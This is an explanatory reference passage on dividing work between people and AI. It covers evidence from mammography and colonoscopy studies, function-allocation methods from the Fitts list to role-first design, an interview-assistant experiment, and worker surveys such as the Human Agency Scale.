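Screening with fewer radiologists caught more cancer without a meaningful rise in false alarms. The finding on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces them. It still met its goal, because the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as "non-inferior".

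The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared in that time. Some would have grown until a later screening found them, and earlier diagnosis may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the number of lowest-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100. The results don't include deaths from breast cancer, the most important outcome.

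The trial also can't separate the benefit of allocating cases from that of assisting radiologists, because women in the AI group had fewer readers and those readers saw risk scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues suspect that the assistance mattered. In two earlier studies that used AI differently in screening, detection rose by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI, although those studies used other software. If they are right, strictly separating the roles of AI and radiologists would lose some of the gain. Assistance may work differently in mammography than in the chest X-ray experiment because the mammography radiologists used the AI in their daily work and learned from follow-up tests whether their recalls had been right.

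Screening programs elsewhere have had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the detection rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was a randomized trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

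### Finding polyps after the AI is switched off

MASAI didn't test how well its radiologists read without AI after having used it. A Polish study examined this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. An AI can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

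*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
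| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. Such a lapse of attention would be a more plausible explanation, it seems, than a loss of skill, which would mean that experts forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like.

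The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers filled the open appointments from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, perhaps on different kinds of patients or more hurriedly. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

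Detection with the AI on was also lower than expected, which is a reason for caution. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28% to about 34%, but they reached only 25%. Either the AI helped much less than expected, or doctors became less careful even when it was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In the last case, part of the apparent deskilling isn't real.

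In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors practice a task less once a tool does it reliably, but argue that this is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling "AI-off" practice. Budzyń and colleagues responded that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

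A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

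| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. The experienced doctors are the best comparison with the Polish doctors, and the margin of error for their result excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate.

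This counts against the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, and the Polish doctors may have missed mostly small ones, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. On the present evidence, doctors may become less watchful when their AI is off, but it is doubtful that a few months of use damages the skill itself.

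Detection rates may also be the wrong thing to protect. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a three-year Japanese study, points out that doctors working without AI kept improving. According to the letter, they also found more large adenomas than doctors using AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese study was observational too, so the unaided doctors may have had sicker patients. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* confirms that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents bowel cancer or deaths from it.

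### When the doctor's involvement doesn't help the patient

Writers, translators and developers who keep a subtask for themselves mostly bear the consequences themselves. If a radiologist insists on reading every image and this makes the results worse, patients are harmed, so her wish to stay involved, however reasonable, is not enough to decide whether she should read them all.

*Beyond autonomy*, an article that opposes autonomous medical AI, describes ChestLink, a system with European certification that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It detects 99.9% of abnormal X-rays and clears 36.4% of normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 are normal. The AI would clear about 1,092 of the normal ones and wrongly clear two of the 2,000 abnormal ones. A radiologist who rechecked the cleared X-rays would have to look at more than 500 to find one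 mistake. She might well miss it, since people are bad at noticing what they almost never see, and she would have less time for patients who are ill.

The argument depends on the 99.9% figure holding in each hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, warns that an AI can be reliable overall and still miss subtle abnormalities, and recommends that radiologists continue to supervise. Even a rare mistake can be serious, for example if the AI clears an X-ray that shows an early tumor. But none of the 21 studies assessed patients' outcomes, so the benefit of having a radiologist check every case is also unproven.

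MASAI is the best evidence available, and it supports using one radiologist instead of two for most mammograms. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test whether any mammograms can go without one. Testing that would require randomly assigning low-risk mammograms to one radiologist or none. Until such a trial is done, keeping one radiologist is a sensible precaution, though it makes women wait longer where radiologists are scarce.

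Preserving skills creates a similar conflict. The Norwegian results suggest that an inexperienced doctor who practices with the AI off will find a sizable polyp in about eight fewer patients per hundred, while experienced doctors do not do measurably worse without it. Unaided practice therefore leads to the most missed polyps when trainees do it, yet they need it most. Practicing on simulated cases, which van de Sande and colleagues also suggest, would avoid some of these misses.

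Radiologists can give up individual cases and still control results if they set the score below which one reader is enough or the AI may clear an X-ray alone. If they also reread a random sample of cleared cases and can lower the limit when they find mistakes, they have more influence over patients' outcomes than if they glanced at every image. They lose that influence if the vendor or the hospital's managers set the limit. Where the law requires a physician's decision for every patient, hospitals can't let the AI clear cases alone, even if that would be safer.

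## Function allocation: from comparing abilities to designing the human role

A hospital that lets an AI clear some X-rays on its own has to decide which ones. Human factors researchers have been looking for a general way to make such decisions, which they call function allocation, since 1951. Their early methods compared what people and machines do well. Some later methods start from the job that would be left for the person, though the most recent of these are largely untested.

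### The Fitts list

Around 1950, the US board planning the country's future air traffic control needed to know which parts of the work people should do. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, studied the problem. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the time and five in which machines surpassed people.

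| People were better at | Machines were better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
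| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Designers who take the Fitts list literally give each function to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. This was still the most widely used allocation method in 1997, according to a review cited by de Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Since then, language models have become able to do much of what the list said humans did better, including recalling relevant facts and improvising. Fitts and colleagues had warned that they couldn't foresee what machines would be able to do.

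They were also more careful than the list suggests. They considered four arrangements: full automation, automation with a person monitoring it, machines doing most of the work while people perform the critical functions, and people doing most of the critical work with better equipment. They had the most doubts about having people monitor machines, because people who do this for long periods get bored and inattentive, and may not understand the situation when they have to take over. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same airspace.

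Fitts and colleagues also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, because activity keeps people alert and maintains their skills. They warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may get worse at flying by hand. These concerns don't follow from comparing abilities. Even if the autopilot flies better than the pilot on every ordinary day, the pilot may still need to fly on some of them to stay in practice.

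### What happens to the work that remains

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when designers automate everything they can, people are left with the remaining tasks, which may not form a sensible job. The operator also has to step in when the machine fails, which takes more skill than routine operation, but she now has less practice. Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" is a recent version of the same problem.

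Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the idea that a machine can simply replace a person in one function. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is another name for such lists.) Automation changes how people do the rest of their work, so they have to adapt their skills and routines. Post-editing, for instance, is a different job from translation. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation "get along together" rather than who does what.

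De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. They defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have automated, not as a guide to engineering decisions. That defense doesn't help a designer much, because companies may automate what machines do better and still create bad jobs. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

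But relative ability does affect results. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, report a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A designer who keeps a person involved in a task that AI does better therefore needs a reason other than current accuracy, such as preserving a skill the person will need later.

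Comparing abilities is also hardest when a designer most needs to do it. In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) expect people to supervise a model while it is weak, work alongside it once it is useful and eventually let it work alone when it is clearly superior. Before that last stage, the model passes through a "zone of uncertainty", in which its performance is close to human performance and it's unclear which tasks the person and the model should each do. Many professional tasks are probably in this zone now.

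### Stages, levels and control

A function can be partly human and partly automatic. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out (as recounted in Zheng, Pan and Lan, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, 2026). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

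Suppose a pipe leaks in a customer's kitchen and an insurance claims assessor handles the claim. She acquires information by collecting the policy, photographs and invoices, and analyzes it by working out what the policy covers and what the repair should cost. Then she decides on a settlement and has the money sent. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a scale of ten levels for the later stages. Applied to her claim, it looks like this:

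| Level | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the assessor decides and pays |
| 2 | Lists all possible settlements |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Pays the recommended amount if she approves |
| 6 | Pays unless she objects within a set time |
| 7 | Pays, then informs her |
| 8 | Pays, and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | Pays, and informs her only if the software selects the case for her attention |
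| 10 | Decides and pays without involving her |

A claim she has no time to read waits at level 5, whereas the insurer pays it at level 6. If she receives far more claims than she can read, level 6 becomes much like level 7, although the design documents still give her a veto.

Like the label "augmented", a level describes only the planned division of work. Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether such frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex work.

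The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a system can have a lot of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can retake the picture. A single scale would show every increase in automation as a loss of human control.

The photographer has this control partly because she sees the result at once and can tell whether she likes it. The assessor can adjust a repair estimate just as easily, but she may not find out it was wrong until a builder opens the wall. Her job can combine high automation with high control only if she can judge the estimate some other way, which usually requires knowing how to make one.

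### Designing the role before the interface

A method from the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland starts from this problem. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's mistakes get harder to detect as it improves, so employers can't rely on people to catch them. A better screen layout won't change that, so designers should decide the person's role before they design the interface.

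Zinsli and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented company that installs heating and ventilation systems and wants AI to help prepare quotations. First, a team of experienced staff, human factors specialists and AI experts uses observation and interviews to study how people do the task in practice. For each subtask, such as analyzing data from past projects or planning the new system, the team records the objective, what the person does, what she needs to know, how she learns it and which colleagues are involved.

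In the second step, the team lists possible AI functions for each subtask, including some that would support the person and some that would replace her. It then describes what she would do if the company adopted each function, and rates that role. Zinsli and colleagues supply these two criteria:

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | She rarely uses the knowledge the subtask requires | She uses it occasionally and at irregular intervals | She uses it continuously and reinforces it regularly |
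| Learning | She gains very little concrete experience | She gains experience that can lead to new ideas, but rarely tests them | She gains experience, reflects on it and can test improvements in practice |

The team can add other criteria, such as motivation, and keeps revising the AI functions until the role is acceptable.

In the example, the AI at first analyzes the project data and writes the requirements for the new system, and the employee checks them. Because she hasn't worked through the data, she may not know the building well enough to tell whether the requirements are right. Automating the analysis also harms the next subtask, planning, because she no longer learns things she needs for it.

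The AI function for planning does better. The employee thinks of possible systems and writes hypotheses about how each would perform, and the AI lists evidence for and against those hypotheses. She keeps using what she knows and may learn something from the evidence.

The team designs the interface only in the third step, using a storyboard with one frame per subtask. The storyboard for the heating company has a text field for the employee's hypotheses and a table for the AI's evidence, but no AI support for analyzing past projects.

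This result is odd because past projects were part of the company's original problem. Staff spent too long on quotations and couldn't use the knowledge in old ones because there were too many. An AI that found the five most similar projects might have saved time and still left the employee to read and analyze them, but the example includes no supportive function for this subtask.

The two criteria are also designed to favor human involvement. A job without any AI could score "high" on both, even if it produced slow and inaccurate quotations. A team would also need to measure speed and accuracy, and decide how much of either to give up for a better role. Zinsli and colleagues report no trial of the method and are still evaluating it in AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic. There is therefore no evidence yet that the roles it produces preserve skills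 or improve decisions.

### Dividing a claims assessor's job

Afroogh and colleagues instead allocate work by risk, meaning how bad the consequences of an error would be, and by complexity. Three levels of each give nine kinds of task, which they match to three roles for AI. AI works alone on simple, low-risk tasks and assists a person on many others. On complex, high-risk tasks, a person leads and the AI has an "adversarial" role, criticizing the person's decision. People's preferences can override these assignments, as when parents read bedtime stories to their children themselves.

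The table shows the results of applying three methods to the assessor's job, assuming that AI is better than she is at everything except inspecting a kitchen and judging an unusual claim. The allocations are illustrative, and other people applying the same methods might choose differently.

| Subtask | By ability | By risk | By quality of the human role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect documents | Automated | Automated | Automated |
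| Inspect the damage | Reserved | Augmented | Reserved |
| Interpret the policy | Automated | Augmented | Augmented; she gives her reading first |
| Estimate the repair cost | Automated | Augmented | Augmented; she estimates first |
| Look for fraud | Automated | Augmented; the AI challenges her view | Augmented; the AI flags claims and she investigates |
| Decide the claim | Reserved | Augmented; the AI challenges her decision | Reserved |

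All three methods automate document collection, where mistakes are easy to correct and she has little to learn. They differ most on interpreting the policy and estimating the cost.

Suppose the policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. If the insurer allocates by ability, the AI reads the policy and the customer's account of a burst pipe, concludes that the policy covers the damage and estimates the repair cost from photographs. The assessor visits the kitchen and sees an old brown stain under the sink, which suggests that the pipe has been dripping for months. She hasn't read the policy, so she may not realize that the stain matters. Her inspection has become less useful even though the insurer left it entirely to her. Dekker and Woods describe this kind of effect.

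If the insurer allocates by risk, the adjuster confirms the AI's reading of the policy before her visit, so she knows to photograph the stain. She also checks the AI's estimate of the repair cost. After some years she will have approved thousands of estimates without making any herself, and may no longer notice a bad one. Afroogh and colleagues rate a task by the harm an error would cause, so their rating leaves out this gradual loss of skill, which isn't an error in any particular claim.

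If the work is allocated by the quality of her role, she estimates the cost before she sees the AI's figure, and she can later compare both with the builder's bill. This should keep her in practice. But if each estimate takes 20 minutes and she handles 12 claims a day, she spends four hours on work that the AI could do in moments, and customers wait longer. She could make her own estimate for only one claim in five, which would take about 48 minutes a day, but nobody knows whether that would be enough practice.

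Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends reviewing at least a sample of delegated work, because a person who delegates frees her attention but loses oversight. Such a review is useful only if she can judge what the AI produces, and the assessor's successor may not be able to if the insurer automates estimates completely.

The ability column will also change as models improve. If an AI can soon inspect a kitchen through the customer's phone, the assessor's only remaining task in that column will be the final decision. The other two columns should be more stable, because a wrongly refused claim will hurt the customer just as much, and the assessor will still need practice to judge an estimate.

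Afroogh and colleagues allocate work by risk and reserve none of it for people alone, because they think working entirely without AI would waste a useful resource. This position is hard to reconcile with a study of medical screening by Dai and Singh, which they cite. The study found that it was sometimes best not to use AI at all for patients at intermediate risk, whose cases were the most uncertain. The position also conflicts with the Swiss example, which keeps AI out of data analysis because people learn from doing it.

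None of the three arrangements is best by every measure. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues that treats allocation as exploring trade-offs between options. An insurer could measure some of these trade-offs by randomly assigning comparable claims to the three arrangements and recording errors and waiting times. After a year, it could ask the assessors in each group to make estimates without AI.

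### Keeping authority separate from the work

The table doesn't show what happens after the AI flags a claim as possible fraud. If a flag automatically freezes the payment, the AI can delay paying a customer, although its task is only to look for signs of fraud. The assessor may have the right to approve the claim but not to lift the freeze.

Zheng and colleagues designed their 9A framework for scientific research partly to make such arrangements visible. Three of its nine concepts, which all begin with A, describe how people and AI organize the work. For each *activity*, a research team names the *actor* who does it and states who has *authority* over the decisions that follow. The other six cover how people and AI coordinate and how to evaluate the result.

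Different people may have authority over different actions, such as proposing, approving, stopping or escalating something. An AI "critic" in a research system may find a flaw in an experiment but lack the authority to stop the experiment. Changing the allocation also requires authority, as when a hospital adjusts the score below which an AI may clear an X-ray alone.

Formal authority can still be weak in practice. Zheng and colleagues describe Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents generate and rank hypotheses and a scientist has the final say over which ones to test in the laboratory. But if she has time to read only the top ten of 200 hypotheses, the agents have already excluded the other 190 by ranking them lower.

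Zheng and colleagues consider a person's approval substantive only if she can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise her approval may become a formality, and she may have to answer for an outcome she couldn't control. The assessor's approval would fail this test if she saw a fraud score without the reasons for it, or if her manager questioned every override.

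The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in real research. Recording who may do what takes time, and Zheng and colleagues accept that simple assistance or mostly automatic work may be better for low-risk tasks that are easy to check. The framework also doesn't replace the other methods, because an insurer could specify everyone's authority perfectly and still give the assessor a job in which she forgets how to estimate a repair.

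### Interviewing with an AI assistant

Most of these methods assume that a designer can tell which subtasks are routine. A study of professional and student researchers who conduct interviews suggests that what counts as routine depends on the person. For *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) built an assistant that listens to a video interview and helps the interviewer ask follow-up questions. In one version, the interviewer pressed a button to get a summary of the last answer and a few keywords. The other version automatically suggested complete questions.

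Eighteen people with interviewing experience each conducted three short interviews, the first without AI and the other two with each version in varying order. The interviewee was always the same trained research assistant, but the interviewers thought they were talking to an ordinary participant.

| Average per interview | No AI | Keywords on request | Automatic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
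| Follow-up questions | 5.8 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Questions that used the AI's help | – | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Questions interviewers thought of themselves | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Length in minutes | 10.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the AI's questions added to the interviewers' own instead of replacing them. This is true per interview, but the interviews with AI were also longer. Per minute, interviewers asked about a fifth fewer questions of their own with either version. They may have been busy reading suggestions or have run out of questions as the interviews went on. Practice and growing familiarity with the interviewee could also explain part of the increase in total questions, because the interview without AI always came first.

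Several interviewers felt they gained control by giving some to the AI, because when it took notes or summarized answers, they could pay more attention to the interviewee and the direction of the conversation. Liu and colleagues call this an "agency paradox". It resembles the case for handing over routine work in other professions, except that here the person can use the freed attention immediately, before an employer can assign more work.

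For others, the same steps were part of the skill. One interviewer didn't want to hand over note-taking because he was still trying to memorize everything. Another said that taking away her cognitive load took away her control. A third still felt in control but "more scattered", because she had to manage the AI as well as the interview.

The suggestions could also push aside the interviewer's own questions. One interviewer called this "creative shadowing" and said an AI's idea could "paint over" the line of inquiry she had been developing. The translators who couldn't "unsee" a machine's wording had a similar problem, but they could put the text down and return to it later, while an interviewer has only a few seconds before the silence gets awkward.

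Good suggestions took more mental effort to handle than bad ones. Interviewers could dismiss a poor question at once, but had to compare a good one with their own while someone was talking to them. One said, "the better it is, the higher the mental workload." A designer who allocates work by ability would give a better AI more of the questioning, but would then have to account for how much its suggestions distract interviewers from listening.

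Interviewers nevertheless rated their control at 6.3 out of 7 with keywords and 6.2 with automatic questions. They could ignore every suggestion, so they did control what they asked. But this didn't ensure that they would still think of the questions they might have come up with on a blank screen. The ratings were nearly identical although only one version waited for a request, so letting the AI take the initiative apparently had little effect on how much control people felt they had.

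Many of them were happy to receive questions from the AI, but they strongly objected to letting it speak to the interviewee. They felt responsible for that person's well-being, and one said she would ignore a suggestion to probe further if the interviewee seemed upset.

The gains in control are the interviewers' own impressions, and nobody independently judged whether the interviews produced better material. The interviewers also knew they wouldn't have to analyze the answers, so they risked less by trying the AI's questions.

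Still, the disagreement over note-taking is a problem for any method that gives a subtask one rating for everyone. Surveys such as the Human Agency Scale, in which workers say how much human involvement a task needs, can show how far opinions differ, but an average would hide interviewers who take notes to help them listen. Even one person's needs can change within an interview. One participant wanted the AI to leave her alone when she had a clear line of inquiry and to step in when she felt scattered. A team using the Swiss method might therefore do better to let her turn the AI's help on and off than to settle the allocation in advance, as long as the switching doesn't become a burden.

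## Asking workers which tasks to hand over: the Human Agency Scale and related surveys

The interviewers who disagreed about note-taking knew things about their own work that a designer would struggle to guess. Several research teams have tried to collect such knowledge on a large scale by listing tasks and asking people how much of each they would give to AI. The results depend heavily on the wording of the questions, and some of the best-known findings reflect what people think AI can do more than what they want.

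### Four reasons to delegate

This approach goes back to Lubars and Tan (2019). *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* proposed that four things affect whether someone will delegate a task to AI: the person's motivation for doing it, its difficulty, the risk if it goes wrong, and trust in the AI. Lubars and Tan collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and gathered about ten responses to each through an online platform for small paid jobs. Respondents imagined either doing the task themselves or asking someone else to do it, with half of the responses in each group. They then chose between no AI, a person leading with AI's help, AI leading with a person's help, and full automation.

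The most popular choice was for a person to lead with AI's help, and no task's average favored full automation. But the cutoff for full automation was high. An average of 3.5 across five responses, each scored from 1 to 4, required at least three people to choose full automation.

Trust was the factor most closely related to delegation. People were also less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Motivation and risk had no statistically significant relationship with delegation, which is surprising, since people might be expected to keep the tasks they enjoy. Respondents barely agreed with each other. When imagining their own tasks, they scored 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the most disputed tasks were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

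### The Stanford audit

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, applied the idea to paid work. It surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, taken from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers first talked about their jobs and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how well AI agents could do each task.

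In one question, workers rated how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. In 69% of the responses that were at least moderately favorable, workers said automation would free up time for higher-value work.

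Strong preferences were rare. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Because most tasks fell in between, the headline figure of 46.1% depends a good deal on the researchers' choice of cutoff.

Results also varied widely between fields. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation."

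Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings to divide the tasks into four zones.

| | AI rated as capable | AI rated as not yet capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers want automation | "Green Light" zone, 43% of tasks | R&D Opportunity zone, 13% |
| Workers don't want automation | "Red Light" zone, 32% | Low Priority zone, 13% |

Editors gave the task of writing articles and newsletters an average of 1.6, one of the lowest scores in the survey, so it belongs in the bottom row. If experts think AI can't write a publishable article, the task is in the Low Priority zone, and nobody has much reason to build a tool for it. Once AI can write one, the task moves to the Red Light zone, although editors' wishes haven't changed. By the audit's figures, 44% of the 844 tasks would be in the Red Light zone if AI could do all of them.

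Investors don't seem to be avoiding tasks that workers don't want automated. When Shao and colleagues matched startups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks in their study, 41% of the matches were in the two zones made up of such tasks. They call this a mismatch, but those zones contain 44% of all the tasks, so the startups seem to be ignoring workers' wishes rather than going against them.

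### Two workers, one task

After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, the audit found that only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation was between tasks. The rest was between people rating the same task, or was noise. This casts doubt on the audit's zones, which assume that most people who do a task want it automated to roughly the same degree.

This makes the ranking of individual tasks unreliable. The standard deviation between tasks was about 0.26 points, compared with about 1.1 between ratings of the same task. The survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average, so chance alone would typically move a task's average by around 0.4 points, more than the typical real difference between tasks. Librarians' reluctance to hand over cataloging (1.67) may show that work which looks routine from outside matters to the people who do it, or it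 may only be the opinion of a few librarians. The overall share of tasks that workers want to automate is more reliable, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

Shao and colleagues defend the averages by showing that the figure rises from 5% to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks. However, they selected tasks on which workers agreed and whose averages were far from the overall mean, which would raise the figure even if much of the agreement were due to chance.

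An employer who used the averages to allocate work would therefore give many people an arrangement they didn't want. Asking workers individually would take little effort and would give them some influence over how they work.

### Five levels of human involvement

The audit also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person contributes to a task that involves AI. The last column applies it to the memorandum of law from the start of this reference.

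| Level | Meaning | Preparing the memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | AI does the task alone | AI delivers a finished memorandum |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input | The lawyer answers a few questions about the facts |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They develop and test the arguments together |
| H4 | AI can't finish successfully without human input | The lawyer has to choose the arguments |
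| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement | The lawyer has to guide every step |

A higher level isn't meant to be better. Shao and colleagues associate H1 and H2 with automation and the other three levels with augmentation.

Workers chose H3 for more tasks than any other level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

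Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected from picking levels at random. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for the remaining quarter. Lawyers, for example, mostly chose H3, while the experts mostly chose H2. Financial examiners, who check whether banks follow the rules, mostly chose H4 where the experts chose H1. One of the largest differences went the other way, with aerospace engineers mostly choosing H3 for work that the experts placed at H5.

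Shao and colleagues read the results as showing that workers generally want more agency than is technically necessary, and expect friction as AI improves.

### "Needed" is not "wanted"

That reading depends on how the workers understood the question. The question was how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about what the task and the AI require. A payroll clerk who hates correcting old errors, but thinks AI would get them wrong, should answer H4. An illustrator who loves drawing, but thinks AI could produce an acceptable picture alone, should answer H1. If both answer literally, the audit will record the clerk as wanting a great deal of agency and the illustrator as wanting none.

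Some workers probably did answer with their wishes in mind. Those who chose H3 or above then picked reasons from a list, which included that the task involved high-stakes decisions they would like to control. But the other reasons concerned things like expertise, physical actions and checking quality, and none was about enjoying the task or wanting to stay good at it.

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same question but treats the answers as workers' opinions about whether automation is feasible. This interpretation is closer to the question's wording. It also changes the meaning of the gap between workers and experts, because the two groups may simply disagree about how good AI is. Either group could be right, since workers know the exceptions in their jobs that a short task description leaves out, while experts know more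 about AI. A gap of this kind would close as evidence about AI's performance accumulated, without anyone giving up something they valued.

So it is safer to say that workers in 45.2% of occupations mostly *expected* to need an equal partnership than that they wanted one. The question about automation is better evidence of their wishes, because they were told to assume that AI could do the task. But that assumption may be hard to keep in mind. When asked how they envisioned using AI, 28% of workers expressed concerns or negative feelings, most commonly that they couldn't trust it to be accurate or reliable.

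The experts' ratings have a different problem, which is that they describe AI as of early 2025, before coding agents became much more reliable that November. The H5 rating for mathematicians, which means that AI could do nothing useful in their work without continuous human involvement, looks out of date. Even at the time, the experts agreed with each other only moderately. Anyone using the zones today should first have current systems attempt the tasks, especially those in the right-hand column.

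### What people do with a chatbot

Researchers can also compare stated wishes with behavior. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the Human Agency Scale to about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. An AI system assigned each conversation a level, and the team saw only totals and summaries.

The person led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of conversations. In 18.2%, the AI did all or nearly all of the work (H1 or H2). Equal partnership (H3) and complete human control (H5) together made up less than 10%, although workers in the earlier audit chose H3 most often.

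The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The audit was about a hypothetical AI agent, while the conversations were with a consumer chatbot, which puts the person in the lead simply by waiting for their input at each turn. The conversation data excluded Claude Code and Cowork, the products designed to work for long periods on their own. Including them would probably have raised the share at H1 and H2. Many of the conversations also had nothing to do with anyone's job.

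Differences between tasks are more informative, because all the conversations used the same interface. The AI did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentations and 53% of those about converting documents, but in 5% of those about personal medical guidance. Within nearly every type of task, however, some people led and others left most of the work to the AI. This fits the audit's finding that the task explains little of what a person wants.

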